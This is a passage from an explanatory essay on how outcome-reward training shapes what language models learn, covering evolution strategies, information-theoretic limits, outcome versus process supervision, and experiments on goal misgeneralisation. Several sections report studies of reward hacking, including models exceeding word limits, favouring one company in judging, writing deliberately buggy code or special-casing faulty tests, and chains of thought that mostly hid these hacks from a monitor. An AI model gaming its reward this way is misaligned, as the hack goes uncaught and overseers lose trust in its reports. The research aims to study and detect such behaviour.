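This is closer to natural selection, since the changes are random and only their results count. But when $\sigma$ is small, the average of $\hat{g}$ over many random draws is almost exactly the policy gradient. With a larger $\sigma$, the average follows the gradient of a smoothed version of $J$, which favours weights for which nearby weights also score well. Random changes generally give a noisier estimate than the policy gradient, because most of any one change is irrelevant to the task. Researchers have nevertheless trained language models this way.

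A developer could replace the policy gradient with evolution strategies and still be raising the same $J$, because $J$ defines which models count as better but not how training searches for them. When several mechanisms score equally well, the starting weights and the search rule determine which one the model ends up with.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose that it can use two cues to fix date bugs. One is the actual leap-year rule, with strength 1, and the other is a pattern in the test dates, with strength 3. Both are present in every training task, and the network passes with probability

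$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 + 3w_2)}}$$

where $w_1$ is its weight on the rule and $w_2$ its weight on the pattern. Any pair of weights for which $w_1 + 3w_2 = 5$ passes 99.3% of the time in training. The last column of the table gives the pass rate on new tasks where the pattern is missing.

| Starting weights | Search rule | Final weights | Pass rate in training | Pass rate without the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
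| 0 and 0 | Follow the gradient | 0.5 and 1.5 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 0 and 0 | Move both weights by equal amounts | 1.25 and 1.25 | 99.3% | 78% |
| 2 and 0 | Follow the gradient | 2.3 and 0.9 | 99.3% | 91% |

A network with both weights at zero would pass half the time, so the first network has learned very little about leap years. The gradient moves $w_2$ three times as fast as $w_1$ because the pattern is the stronger cue. Moving both weights equally is a crude version of Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. In the third row, the network already relied on the rule before training, and it needed less weight on the pattern.

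This supports one of the arguments for optimism based on pretraining. If a model already tends to solve problems properly, outcome training may leave that tendency largely in place. But the good result in the third row comes from the starting weights, since $J$ is the same in all three rows.

### Eight attempts at the leap-year bug

Suppose a model attempts the leap-year task eight times and passes twice. In one passing rollout it finds the missing rule and adds it. In the other it guesses which dates the tests use and hard-codes the answers. The mean score is $2/8 = 0.25$.

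Many training algorithms subtract this mean from each score to get the advantage. Subtracting a suitable average makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction. The two passing rollouts, the sound repair and the hard-coded one, each have an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$, and the six failures each have $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. Some algorithms also divide by the standard deviation, which changes these values to about +1.73 and −0.58 but still gives both repairs the same advantage.

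That number applies to every token. If the model wasted a page on a false lead before finding the real bug, training makes the false lead more probable too. If a failed rollout contained a correct diagnosis and a typing mistake in the last line, training makes the diagnosis less probable. Over many rollouts these errors tend to average out, because correct diagnoses turn up more often in rollouts that pass. Outcome training slowly solves credit assignment this way, but averaging can't distinguish the sound repair from the shortcut if both always pass.

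What happens next depends on how often the model produces each of them. A very simple example is a policy with three options, each with one adjustable number that sets its probability. At first, it hard-codes 15% of the time, repairs the program properly 10% of the time and fails 75% of the time. The table compares exact policy-gradient training with a simple model of natural selection, in which each option's share grows in proportion to its success.

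| | At the start (25% pass) | When 50% pass | When 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 15% shortcut, 10% sound | 32% shortcut, 18% sound | 87% shortcut, 12% sound |
| Selection | 15% shortcut, 10% sound | 30% shortcut, 20% sound | 59% shortcut, 40% sound |

Selection multiplies both successful options by the same factor, so their ratio stays at three to two. The policy gradient raises an option's logit in proportion to its advantage times how often the model chooses it. The shortcut is a little more common at first, so its logit rises faster, which makes it more common still, until it nearly takes over. If the sound repair had started with the 15%, it would have nearly taken over instead.

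The figures are only illustrative, because the options in a real network share most of their weights. But they show that gradient training can turn a small initial preference into a large one even when the score does not favor the preferred option. In this respect, the policy gradient is more sensitive to the starting point than selection is.

### How many bits are in a score

One can also ask how much information a score contains. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A test that a model passes with probability $p$ yields on average at most

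$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt. At the success rate in the example, $p = 0.25$, this is 0.81 bits. It is 1 bit if the model passes half the time and about 0.08 if it passes 1% of the time. If the model always passes or always fails, it is zero, and so are all the advantages.

Suppose instead that a grader marks each of twenty reasoning steps right or wrong. The marks can carry twenty bits only if the steps are independent and each is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 90% of the steps are right, the maximum falls to 9.4 bits. If the grader marks only the first serious mistake, as the annotators did for Uesato and colleagues, there are twenty-one possible results, which carry at most 4.4 bits, still about five times as much as the pass or fail.

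Biologists have tried to calculate the corresponding limit for natural selection. If a pair of animals has sixteen young and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which provides at most 3 bits of information. Yudkowsky (2007) used this reasoning in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to estimate a limit for mammals of roughly one bit per generation, shared across the entire gene pool. Yudkowsky also calculated that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes, but withdrew that calculation when a simulation failed to reproduce the expected result.

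The idea goes back at least to Motoo Kimura, who published a limit in 1961. According to *Fruit of Preterition*, a tutorial that collects several of these results, the number of bits needed to spread a gene to the whole population depends on how rare the gene was at first. A gene that starts as a single copy among 1,024 needs $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, so at one bit per generation it would take at least ten generations to spread, even if selection acted on nothing else.

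Later estimates vary widely. In 1995 Worden argued that a species typically gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation. David MacKay calculated that a population gains about one bit per generation if new variation comes from mutation alone, but that sexual reproduction can raise this to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits, or about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits. His model assumes that each gene adds separately to fitness, which is often untrue.

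Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define the information in a population as the difference, in bits, between the populations that selection tends to produce and those that chance alone would produce. In one generation it can grow by at most

$$k\,N\,C$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. $C$ measures how unequally the animals reproduce. It is 1 bit if the fitter half have all the offspring.

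Kimura and Worden set limits that were lower by a factor of $N$ because they left out chance, and so in effect described strong selection. Selection that spreads a gene through a population in one generation gains only one bit per unit of $C$, while selection that acts weakly on many genes can gain up to $N$ bits per unit. For a population of 10,000 with $C = 0.03$, the bound is about 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some undid earlier adaptations.

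So natural selection may have received more information than the early limits suggest, and a single outcome score carries little by comparison. One attempt at each of the Qwen Team's 800,000 tasks would yield at most 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes. Developers have an advantage over selection mainly because they can collect scores much faster than animals can breed. The comparison is rough because $H(p)$ is the most a learner could get from a result, while the biologists' measure concerns what selection achieved.

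No number of scores can distinguish between two mechanisms that pass all the same tasks, so the number of bits also matters less for determining motives than it might seem.

### When totals reveal the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, training on outcomes doesn't need vastly more data than training on step labels, even though step labels carry much more information.

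They consider tasks with $H$ steps. At each step $h$ the model is in some situation $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$, which earns a reward $r^\star(s_h, a_h)$. Under process supervision the learner sees each of these rewards. Under outcome supervision it sees only their total:

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^\star(s_h, a_h)$$

The learner has a fixed collection of $n$ rollouts from some earlier policy. It looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose totals fit the recorded totals as closely as possible, then treats $\hat r$ as the true reward. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the total. One receipt is little help, but a few hundred with different combinations of items may be enough.

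Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a new policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the total that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and leaving out a constant factor,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old policy did. If the new policy relies on steps that rarely occur in the data, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak, because the data contain little information about those steps.

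Surprisingly, $C$ concerns single steps rather than whole sequences of steps. Jia and colleagues show that errors in $\hat r$, such as being too high early in a rollout and too low later, can't cancel much in the data without also cancelling under the new policy. In their setting, what follows a situation doesn't depend on how the model got there. If two routes to the same situation had different early errors, the later errors couldn't cancel both, and some of the totals would be wrong.

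The data needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as a power of $H$ rather than exponentially, which is what "no harder up to polynomial factors" means. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows more precisely that, in the worst case, learning from totals takes about $H$ times as many rollouts as learning from step rewards. A task with twenty steps would need roughly twenty times as many, and a developer might gladly run them to avoid hiring people to grade steps.

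Coverage is harder to obtain for language models. The situation at each token is the entire text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps therefore essentially becomes coverage of whole rollouts. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of twenty particular choices, it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the complete rollout.

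### When they don't

The guarantee also depends on how the step rewards combine. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which each step succeeds or fails and the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds, so the outcome is the product of the step rewards rather than their sum. They prove that any learner may need a number of rollouts that grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With twenty steps, their bound implies that a learner could need more than 260,000 rollouts to get within an eighth of the best possible success rate.

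A lock with twenty switches shows why. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, nearly every attempt fails, and an attempt with nineteen switches right gives the same result as one with none. If each switch clicked when it was in the right position, one attempt would be enough. A program that must pass all its tests is more like this lock than like a shopping receipt, where each item adds to the total. A pretrained model's attempts aren't random, though. In the eight-rollout example, the model already succeeds a quarter of the time, and training can build on those successes.

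Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather their own data, which is closer to how developers train language models. They again found that learning from outcomes takes only about $H$ times as many attempts as learning from step rewards when coverage is good. But outcomes can be inadequate even when there are few steps. They constructed two-step problems that are easy to learn with step rewards, but with outcomes alone, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward.

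All of these results compare two ways of learning to get a high outcome score. The step rewards add up to the outcome, and the learner succeeds if its policy scores well. Jia and colleagues don't guarantee that the fitted step rewards will be correct. Different step rewards can fit the same outcomes, just as any split of two items' combined price fits the totals if the items always appear on the same receipt.

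Often, a developer who labels reasoning steps instead wants to know whether the reasons are good. A grader would mark the diagnosis in the lucky repair as wrong even though the outcome score is 1. These marks don't add up to the outcome score, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Collecting more outcomes would not help a learner determine what its developer considers legitimate. Suppose one developer considers hard-coding the test dates legitimate and another considers it cheating. If both run the same tests on the same rollouts, they record the same scores, so a learner that receives only those scores can't distinguish between the two developers.

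Any score can be written as a sum of step rewards by giving the last step the full score and every other step zero, which is how Xi and colleagues define outcome supervision. This satisfies the assumption, but the step rewards give no information about the reasoning. The difficulty is then in coverage, because the last step's reward has to depend on everything before it.

The same limit applies to step labels that developers compute from outcomes. A common method is to stop a rollout partway, let the model continue many times from that point, and count how often it passes. Each step is then marked by how much it raises the pass rate. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these improvements leaves the best policy unchanged if the estimates are accurate, and show that rewarding the expected final score at each step instead can lead to a worse policy. But if the pass rate is 25% before the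 model decides to hard-code the dates and 95% afterwards, that decision earns a mark of +0.70, perhaps the highest in the rollout.

Xi and colleagues locate mistakes in another way. They start the model near the end of a correct solution, where it has only a few steps left to get wrong, and gradually move the starting point back to the beginning. Across eight reasoning tasks, this improved on ordinary outcome training by an average of 4.1 points. The method makes credit assignment easier, but faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer still receives full reward.

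Labels for the reasoning must come from a source other than the outcome, such as a person or another model that reads the steps. Adding them to the reward makes $J$ depend on both the chain of thought and the final program, so training can favour the sound repair over the lucky one. But two networks that produce the same text with the same probabilities still have the same $J$, even if the text is faithful in only one of them.

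The reward could separate those two only if it depended on something inside the network, such as a probe's reading of the activations. Even then, any two networks that produced the same text and probe readings would have the same $J$.

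## Experiments on what models learn from outcome reward alone

When two mechanisms score equally well, training still ends with one or the other. Researchers can find out which by training a model on tasks where two aims lead to the same behaviour, then testing it on tasks where they lead to different behaviour.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses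 this agent to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The agent's failure was therefore goal misgeneralisation, not reward misspecification. It scored badly as soon as the coin was moved, whereas a model that exploits a misspecified reward scores well.

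*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A baseline agent that ignored the coin ran into it in 55.5% of levels. The small gap may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Another agent trained by Langosco and colleagues resembles the evolutionary story more closely. It earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare such stand-ins for the rewarded goal with the human taste for rich food.

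"Go right" is only a guess about what the coin agent learned to do, and it might have learned to head for the wall instead. To check, the team made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So two parts of the same system, trained together on the same reward, had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Tests like this can only rule out the aims that experimenters think of testing.

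Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a proof that if the situations that separate two goals are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can have a nearly perfect average score. The paper proposes judging the agent by its worst shortfall instead of its average score, so that a rare level counts as much as a common one. This helps only if the pool of training levels contains at least one level that separates the goals.

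### Which aim training settles on

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes and rewarded each one for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on a single object, then trained 96 copies of those agents on a second one. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, in 276 different pairings.

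The agents' choices between two objects were orderly, even though training had never rewarded such choices. A single score for each object, representing how much an agent favoured it, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order in which an agent trained on them could significantly change its final preferences.

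Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test, where an agent trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preference evidently depends on details of the objects, the network or the training. Even so, Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences well from the training history, using a model with only a few variables. Preferences that the score doesn't determine may still be predictable from other facts about training.

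These agents were small networks trained from scratch. Language models are pretrained first, and there is now good evidence that this starting point matters a great deal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OLMo-2, saved shortly before and shortly after its developers began adding more task-focused text to its training data. They trained both on the same recorded solutions to arithmetic problems, with the same randomly assigned rewards. On solutions written by the later version, accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points in the later version and 2.9 in the earlier one. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities the models already had.

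A developer may be unable to see such differences in advance. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in the random seeds that set their starting weights and the order of their training data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after the same fine-tuning, their performance on a test of generalisation varied by a factor of 7.2.

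Both of these studies measured skill, while *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closer to measuring reasons. It repeats an earlier experiment on six language models. The researchers first trained some copies of each model on documents connecting cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents connecting it with America. They then fine-tuned copies of each kind on the same examples in favour of cream cheese. If the documents had supplied a reason for liking it, the examples should have made the first group keener on affordable things and the second keener on American ones. The documents alone shifted attitudes, but there was only weak evidence that they changed what the models learned from the examples. In three of the six models, pro-American sentiment was stronger without the cream cheese examples than with them. The experiment used training on examples, not reinforcement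 learning, but it gives a reason not to assume that developers can easily choose which motive an ambiguous signal will produce.

### When the reward contradicts the instructions

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what a language model writes in its chain of thought while it learns to do something other than what its prompt requests. Each of their three tasks had a true reward that matched the instruction and a misspecified reward that favoured something else.

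| Task and instruction | True reward favours | Misspecified reward favours | Hacking after true reward | Hacking after misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: answer within a word limit | Answers within the limit | Answers over the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging: compare two responses fairly | An equal split | 90% for the response labelled as Gemini's, 10% for Claude's | 0% | 93–100% |
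| Coding: write a program that passes all tests | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 11–15% | 59–67% |

In the judging task, people had rated the two responses equally good. The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Yan and Hewitt trained each model separately on each reward, using identical prompts and three random seeds. On average, the models trained on the misspecified reward hacked 87% of the time, and the controls did so 5% of the time.

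A second language model then monitored the prompt, the intended task and the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, models wrote answers up to three times the limit after a chain of thought that was mostly about staying within it. In the judging task, the chains of thought rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", while in others it included a draft of the program, in which the monitor could find the faults. A weaker monitor caught fewer hacks in the length and coding tasks but did about as badly in the judging task, where the chains of thought contained little evidence for even a strong monitor to find.

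One would expect this from a score that depends only on the answer. The models already tended to discuss their instructions, and discussing the word limit did not lower their score as long as the answer broke the limit.

The chains of thought still affected the answers. Yan and Hewitt took chains of thought from the hacking models and had the original, untrained models write answers from them. In the length task, the untrained models then broke the limit 85–93% of the time, although Yan and Hewitt had set the limits so that about 90% of the models' earlier answers would have met them. The chains of thought listed so many topics to cover that an overlong answer was almost inevitable, even though there was no explicit plan to write one. The reasoning therefore contained much of the cause of the hack, but in a form the monitor usually missed.

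The models learned to exceed the limit even when the prompt did not contradict the reward. In a variant of the length task, Yan and Hewitt removed the limit from the prompt but still rewarded answers that exceeded it. Two models again exceeded it every time, and Nemotron did so 66% of the time. Detection became worse for gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron but better for gpt-oss-120b, whose chains of thought listed more topics. This behavior is harder to call hacking, because the prompt gave the models no limit to disobey.

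The experiment provides limited evidence about ties, because the misspecified rewards scored the hack above the honest answer, whereas the tests in the leap-year example scored the two equally. In the coding task, a correct program earned nothing, although it would pass a real test suite with gaps. The high hack rates therefore indicate only that the models learned the behaviour that scored higher. The score did not depend on the model's reasoning or motive. A model that exceeds every limit may be aiming at length or at reward, or it may have picked up a habit of listing more topics, and the hack rate is the same in each case.

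### Stated reasons in people and in models

Evolved creatures are similar in some ways. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby would say he loves the baby, and would not mention passing on his genes. Selection favoured getting up, and it acted on his explanation only if the explanation affected how many children survived.

But the father's explanation is probably true. Love does get him out of bed, and reproduction explains why people came to love their children, so the two accounts are compatible. When a model writes about staying under 909 words and then produces twice that many, its account conflicts with what it does. A better human parallel might be a man who says he is on a diet while eating cake.

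Natural selection also involved no instructions, whereas Yan and Hewitt's models had one in every prompt. Discussing the instruction was a habit from earlier training, which may be the whole reason their reasoning sounded obedient. People, by contrast, explain themselves to others, and if Frank is right that people who seem trustworthy find better partners, selection has had a very long time to act on those explanations. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, training lasted between 120 and 800 steps and the reward did not depend on how anyone judged the chain of thought, so the models had no incentive to hide anything. This makes the mismatch less sinister, but a developer who relies on the monitor would still miss the hack.

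### Teaching a model to state its reward

A developer can also tell a model what its reward favours, which selection could never do for an animal. Yan and Hewitt's method for doing this, reward description training, doesn't require the developer to know beforehand that the reward is wrong.

The developer first trains the model normally, regularly saving its answers to 50 prompts and their rewards. A language model then reads answers to the five prompts whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what earns high reward. The developer keeps the description that most improves the untrained model's score when added to the prompt. For the length task, one description was that high reward came from exceeding the 1,351-word limit.

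Training then starts again from the original model. Half of the rollouts for each prompt include the description and half don't, so that training can compare reasoning that mentions the description with reasoning that doesn't. The algorithm leaves the description out of the prompt when it updates the weights, so the model learns to produce reasoning that mentions the description from the ordinary prompt alone. Afterward, models in the coding task wrote sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

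The share of cases the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. Hacking fell only slightly, from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b, whose hacking rate in the length task fell from 100% to 45%. The method mainly makes a bad reward visible so that a developer can correct it.

There were also more false alarms. To combine the two kinds of error, Yan and Hewitt multiplied the share of rollouts flagged in the models trained on the misspecified reward by the share left unflagged in the controls. A perfect monitor would score 1. The average rose from 0.17 to 0.59, but in the judging task it reached only 0.15 to 0.44, largely because the monitor flagged many controls. A stricter score, which also penalises flags on harmless rollouts from the models trained on the misspecified reward, rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Some of those flags were reasonable, because in the coding task a program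 that failed every test didn't count as a hack, even if the model had written that it meant to include a bug.

The false alarms in the judging task may not all be mistakes either. The description of the true reward was roughly that an exact tie scored best regardless of quality, and the controls learned to reason that way. Every pair of responses in the data really was a tie, so judging fairly earned the same reward as always answering fifty-fifty. The controls may have learned to always answer fifty-fifty, which would be another case of goal misgeneralisation.

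The description was sometimes wrong. One control model in the coding task had a reward that depended on passing all the tests, but the description included a false warning that valid but unconventional programs might be rejected. A developer who used this description would be training a well-trained model to hold a suspicious and false account of its reward.

It is also unclear whether a model that states the description acts on it. When untrained models continued from the new chains of thought in the coding task, they hacked 58% of the time, compared with 30% with the old ones, so the text can influence an answer. But the trained model might have learned to recite the description while reaching its answer some other way. Since the descriptions come from comparing scores, they also can't distinguish between aims that score the same. For the coin agent, "reaches the coin" and "reaches the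 right-hand end" would have fitted the rewards equally well.

### Honest answers and suspicious reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested whether a perfect grader that never rewards a hack is enough to keep a model from learning to hack. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong and could be passed only by treating its input as a special case. When also told to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, the model special-cased 28% of the time.

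The team then sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only solutions without special-casing. They used a language model to screen out hacks, then searched the rest by hand and found two or three it had missed, which left 146 examples. They deleted the instruction about passing the tests from these examples and fine-tuned the original model on them. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model special-cased significantly more often than before. A model fine-tuned with the instruction kept did so less often.

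The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of it, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test and then wrote the correct program anyway. Fine-tuning made all of this text more probable, including the part about cheating. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) regards the result as support for his view, held since 2022, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On this view, a model's reasons for doing the right thing matter as well as whether it does so.

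A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that this conflates two claims. The experiment supports the claim that training on a line of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common. It doesn't test whether training strengthens the internal computation that originally produced an answer, because gradient descent makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same tokens. Another commenter suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would help to isolate the cause. The team agreed but had not run that experiment.

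The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. Presumably the examples taught models both to consider special-casing and to decide against it, so models that already considered it learned only to decide against it. Every model still hacked more than it did after fine-tuning with the instruction left in.

ariana_azarbal and colleagues say that their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. It relied on reasoning written under one prompt and taught under another, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do. But it is a clear case in which the label on every answer was right and the behaviour still got worse. It is also an argument for giving feedback on the chain of thought, which has difficulties of its own.

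### Same reward, different search

Researchers can use evolution strategies to change the search method used in training while keeping the reward fixed. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights, testing only 30 randomly altered copies at each step. They compared the results with those of GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at it.

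One experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the question asks for a primary colour and the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, unless training included a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies reached similar rewards without this penalty, and the researchers saw no nonsense in any of those runs.

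This is a real tie, and GRPO and evolution strategies resolved it differently. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each method explores. GRPO samples one token at a time and can find by chance a single symbol that earns a reward. Evolution strategies favour weights when nearby weights also score well, and if one model happens to find a trick, there may be few nearby models that share it. They had no direct evidence for this explanation, and the experiment covered one model and one simple reward, with four runs for each setting.

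Later studies disagree on whether evolution strategies outperform GRPO. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle for every model they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO slightly ahead on almost every task. They also found that training with evolution strategies gradually weakened an earlier skill, with results on a test of common sense falling about 10% from their best, while GRPO left that skill roughly intact.

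Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared how evolution strategies and GRPO changed the weights of a four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on four tasks was broadly similar, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 times as far, in a direction almost unrelated to GRPO's. When the model trained on the tasks one after another, learning one task also disturbed its answers on the others more under evolution strategies, though this varied widely between runs. General knowledge scores fell by 3.7 points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 under GRPO, while instruction-following scores rose by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

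Hoy and colleagues explain most of the extra movement as a random walk. Many changes to the weights don't affect performance on the task, so the reward neither reinforces nor corrects them, and they accumulate by chance. Gene variants that don't affect fitness drift through a population in much the same way. Drift that is harmless on the training task may still affect other abilities, as the loss of general knowledge suggests.

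These comparisons measured a behaviour (producing nonsense symbols) and a change in ability (forgetting), but nothing one would naturally call a motive. A more informative experiment would train language models by both methods on tasks where an honest solution and a shortcut score the same, then test them on tasks where only the honest solution works.

Evolution strategies could also change what a developer can reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them because each altered copy of the model can answer several separate prompts before it receives a score. The reward can then depend on whether a model's answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Similarly, a developer could reward a model for doing what it said in another conversation that it would do. A model could still be consistent in pursuing an unintended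 aim, as the coin agent was in running to the right.

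## Experiments comparing feedback on answers with feedback on reasoning steps

The obvious remedy for a score that ignores reasoning is to grade the reasoning as well. Reinforcement learning produces too many rollouts for people to read, so developers have people grade the reasoning in a sample and then train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict their judgments.

### How developers build a process reward model

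Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first serious mistake in each solution, then labelled all the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. This gave them 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions, which they used to train a language model to predict the label after each step.

An outcome reward model works in the same way but learns from different labels. Every step gets the label "correct" if the final answer is right and "incorrect" if it is wrong. A program can easily produce these labels by checking answers. Programs can also try to label individual steps, for example by matching the numbers in intermediate calculations, but this worked slightly less well than human marks in Uesato and colleagues' tests.

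Developers can use either kind of model to choose among finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step has a 98% chance of being correct, but only 0.08 if one of those chances drops to 10%.

The scores can also be used in training. In Uesato and colleagues' version, the model generated 96 candidates for the next step, the process reward model picked the best, and the model continued from there. Fine-tuning on the finished solutions then made steps like the chosen ones more probable.

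### Grade-school mathematics in 2022

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with correct answers, how often human raters found a mistake in the steps. Some runs started from a model given only five worked examples in its prompt. Others started from a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions, which is itself a kind of process supervision because the model learns to imitate every step.

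| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | How the team chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | On answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | On answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | On answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
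| Five examples | On outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | On outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | On process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained with feedback on answers got the answers right roughly as often as models trained with feedback on reasoning steps. The first two rows differ by about one percentage point, which fits Jia and colleagues' later theorem that a model can learn to score well from outcomes almost as efficiently as from step labels.

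The differences in reasoning were larger. Uesato and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 12.4%, which they give as the best result for reinforcement learning directly on answers, and 3.8% for their best process-based method. One of the flawed solutions answered a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer.

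However, this contrast exaggerates the process reward model's contribution, because the 12.4% run started from five examples and the 3.8% run started from human solutions. Reinforcement learning on answers that also started from human solutions had a rate of 3.7%. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough. The model seems to have needed some source of information about good steps, but the human solutions could supply most of it.

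The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for whether the answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. This would explain why reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model produced much sounder reasoning than reinforcement learning on answers when both started from five examples.

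They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In the leap-year task, a solution that hard-codes the expected dates always passes, so an outcome reward model would presumably learn to rate it highly.

### Harder problems in 2023

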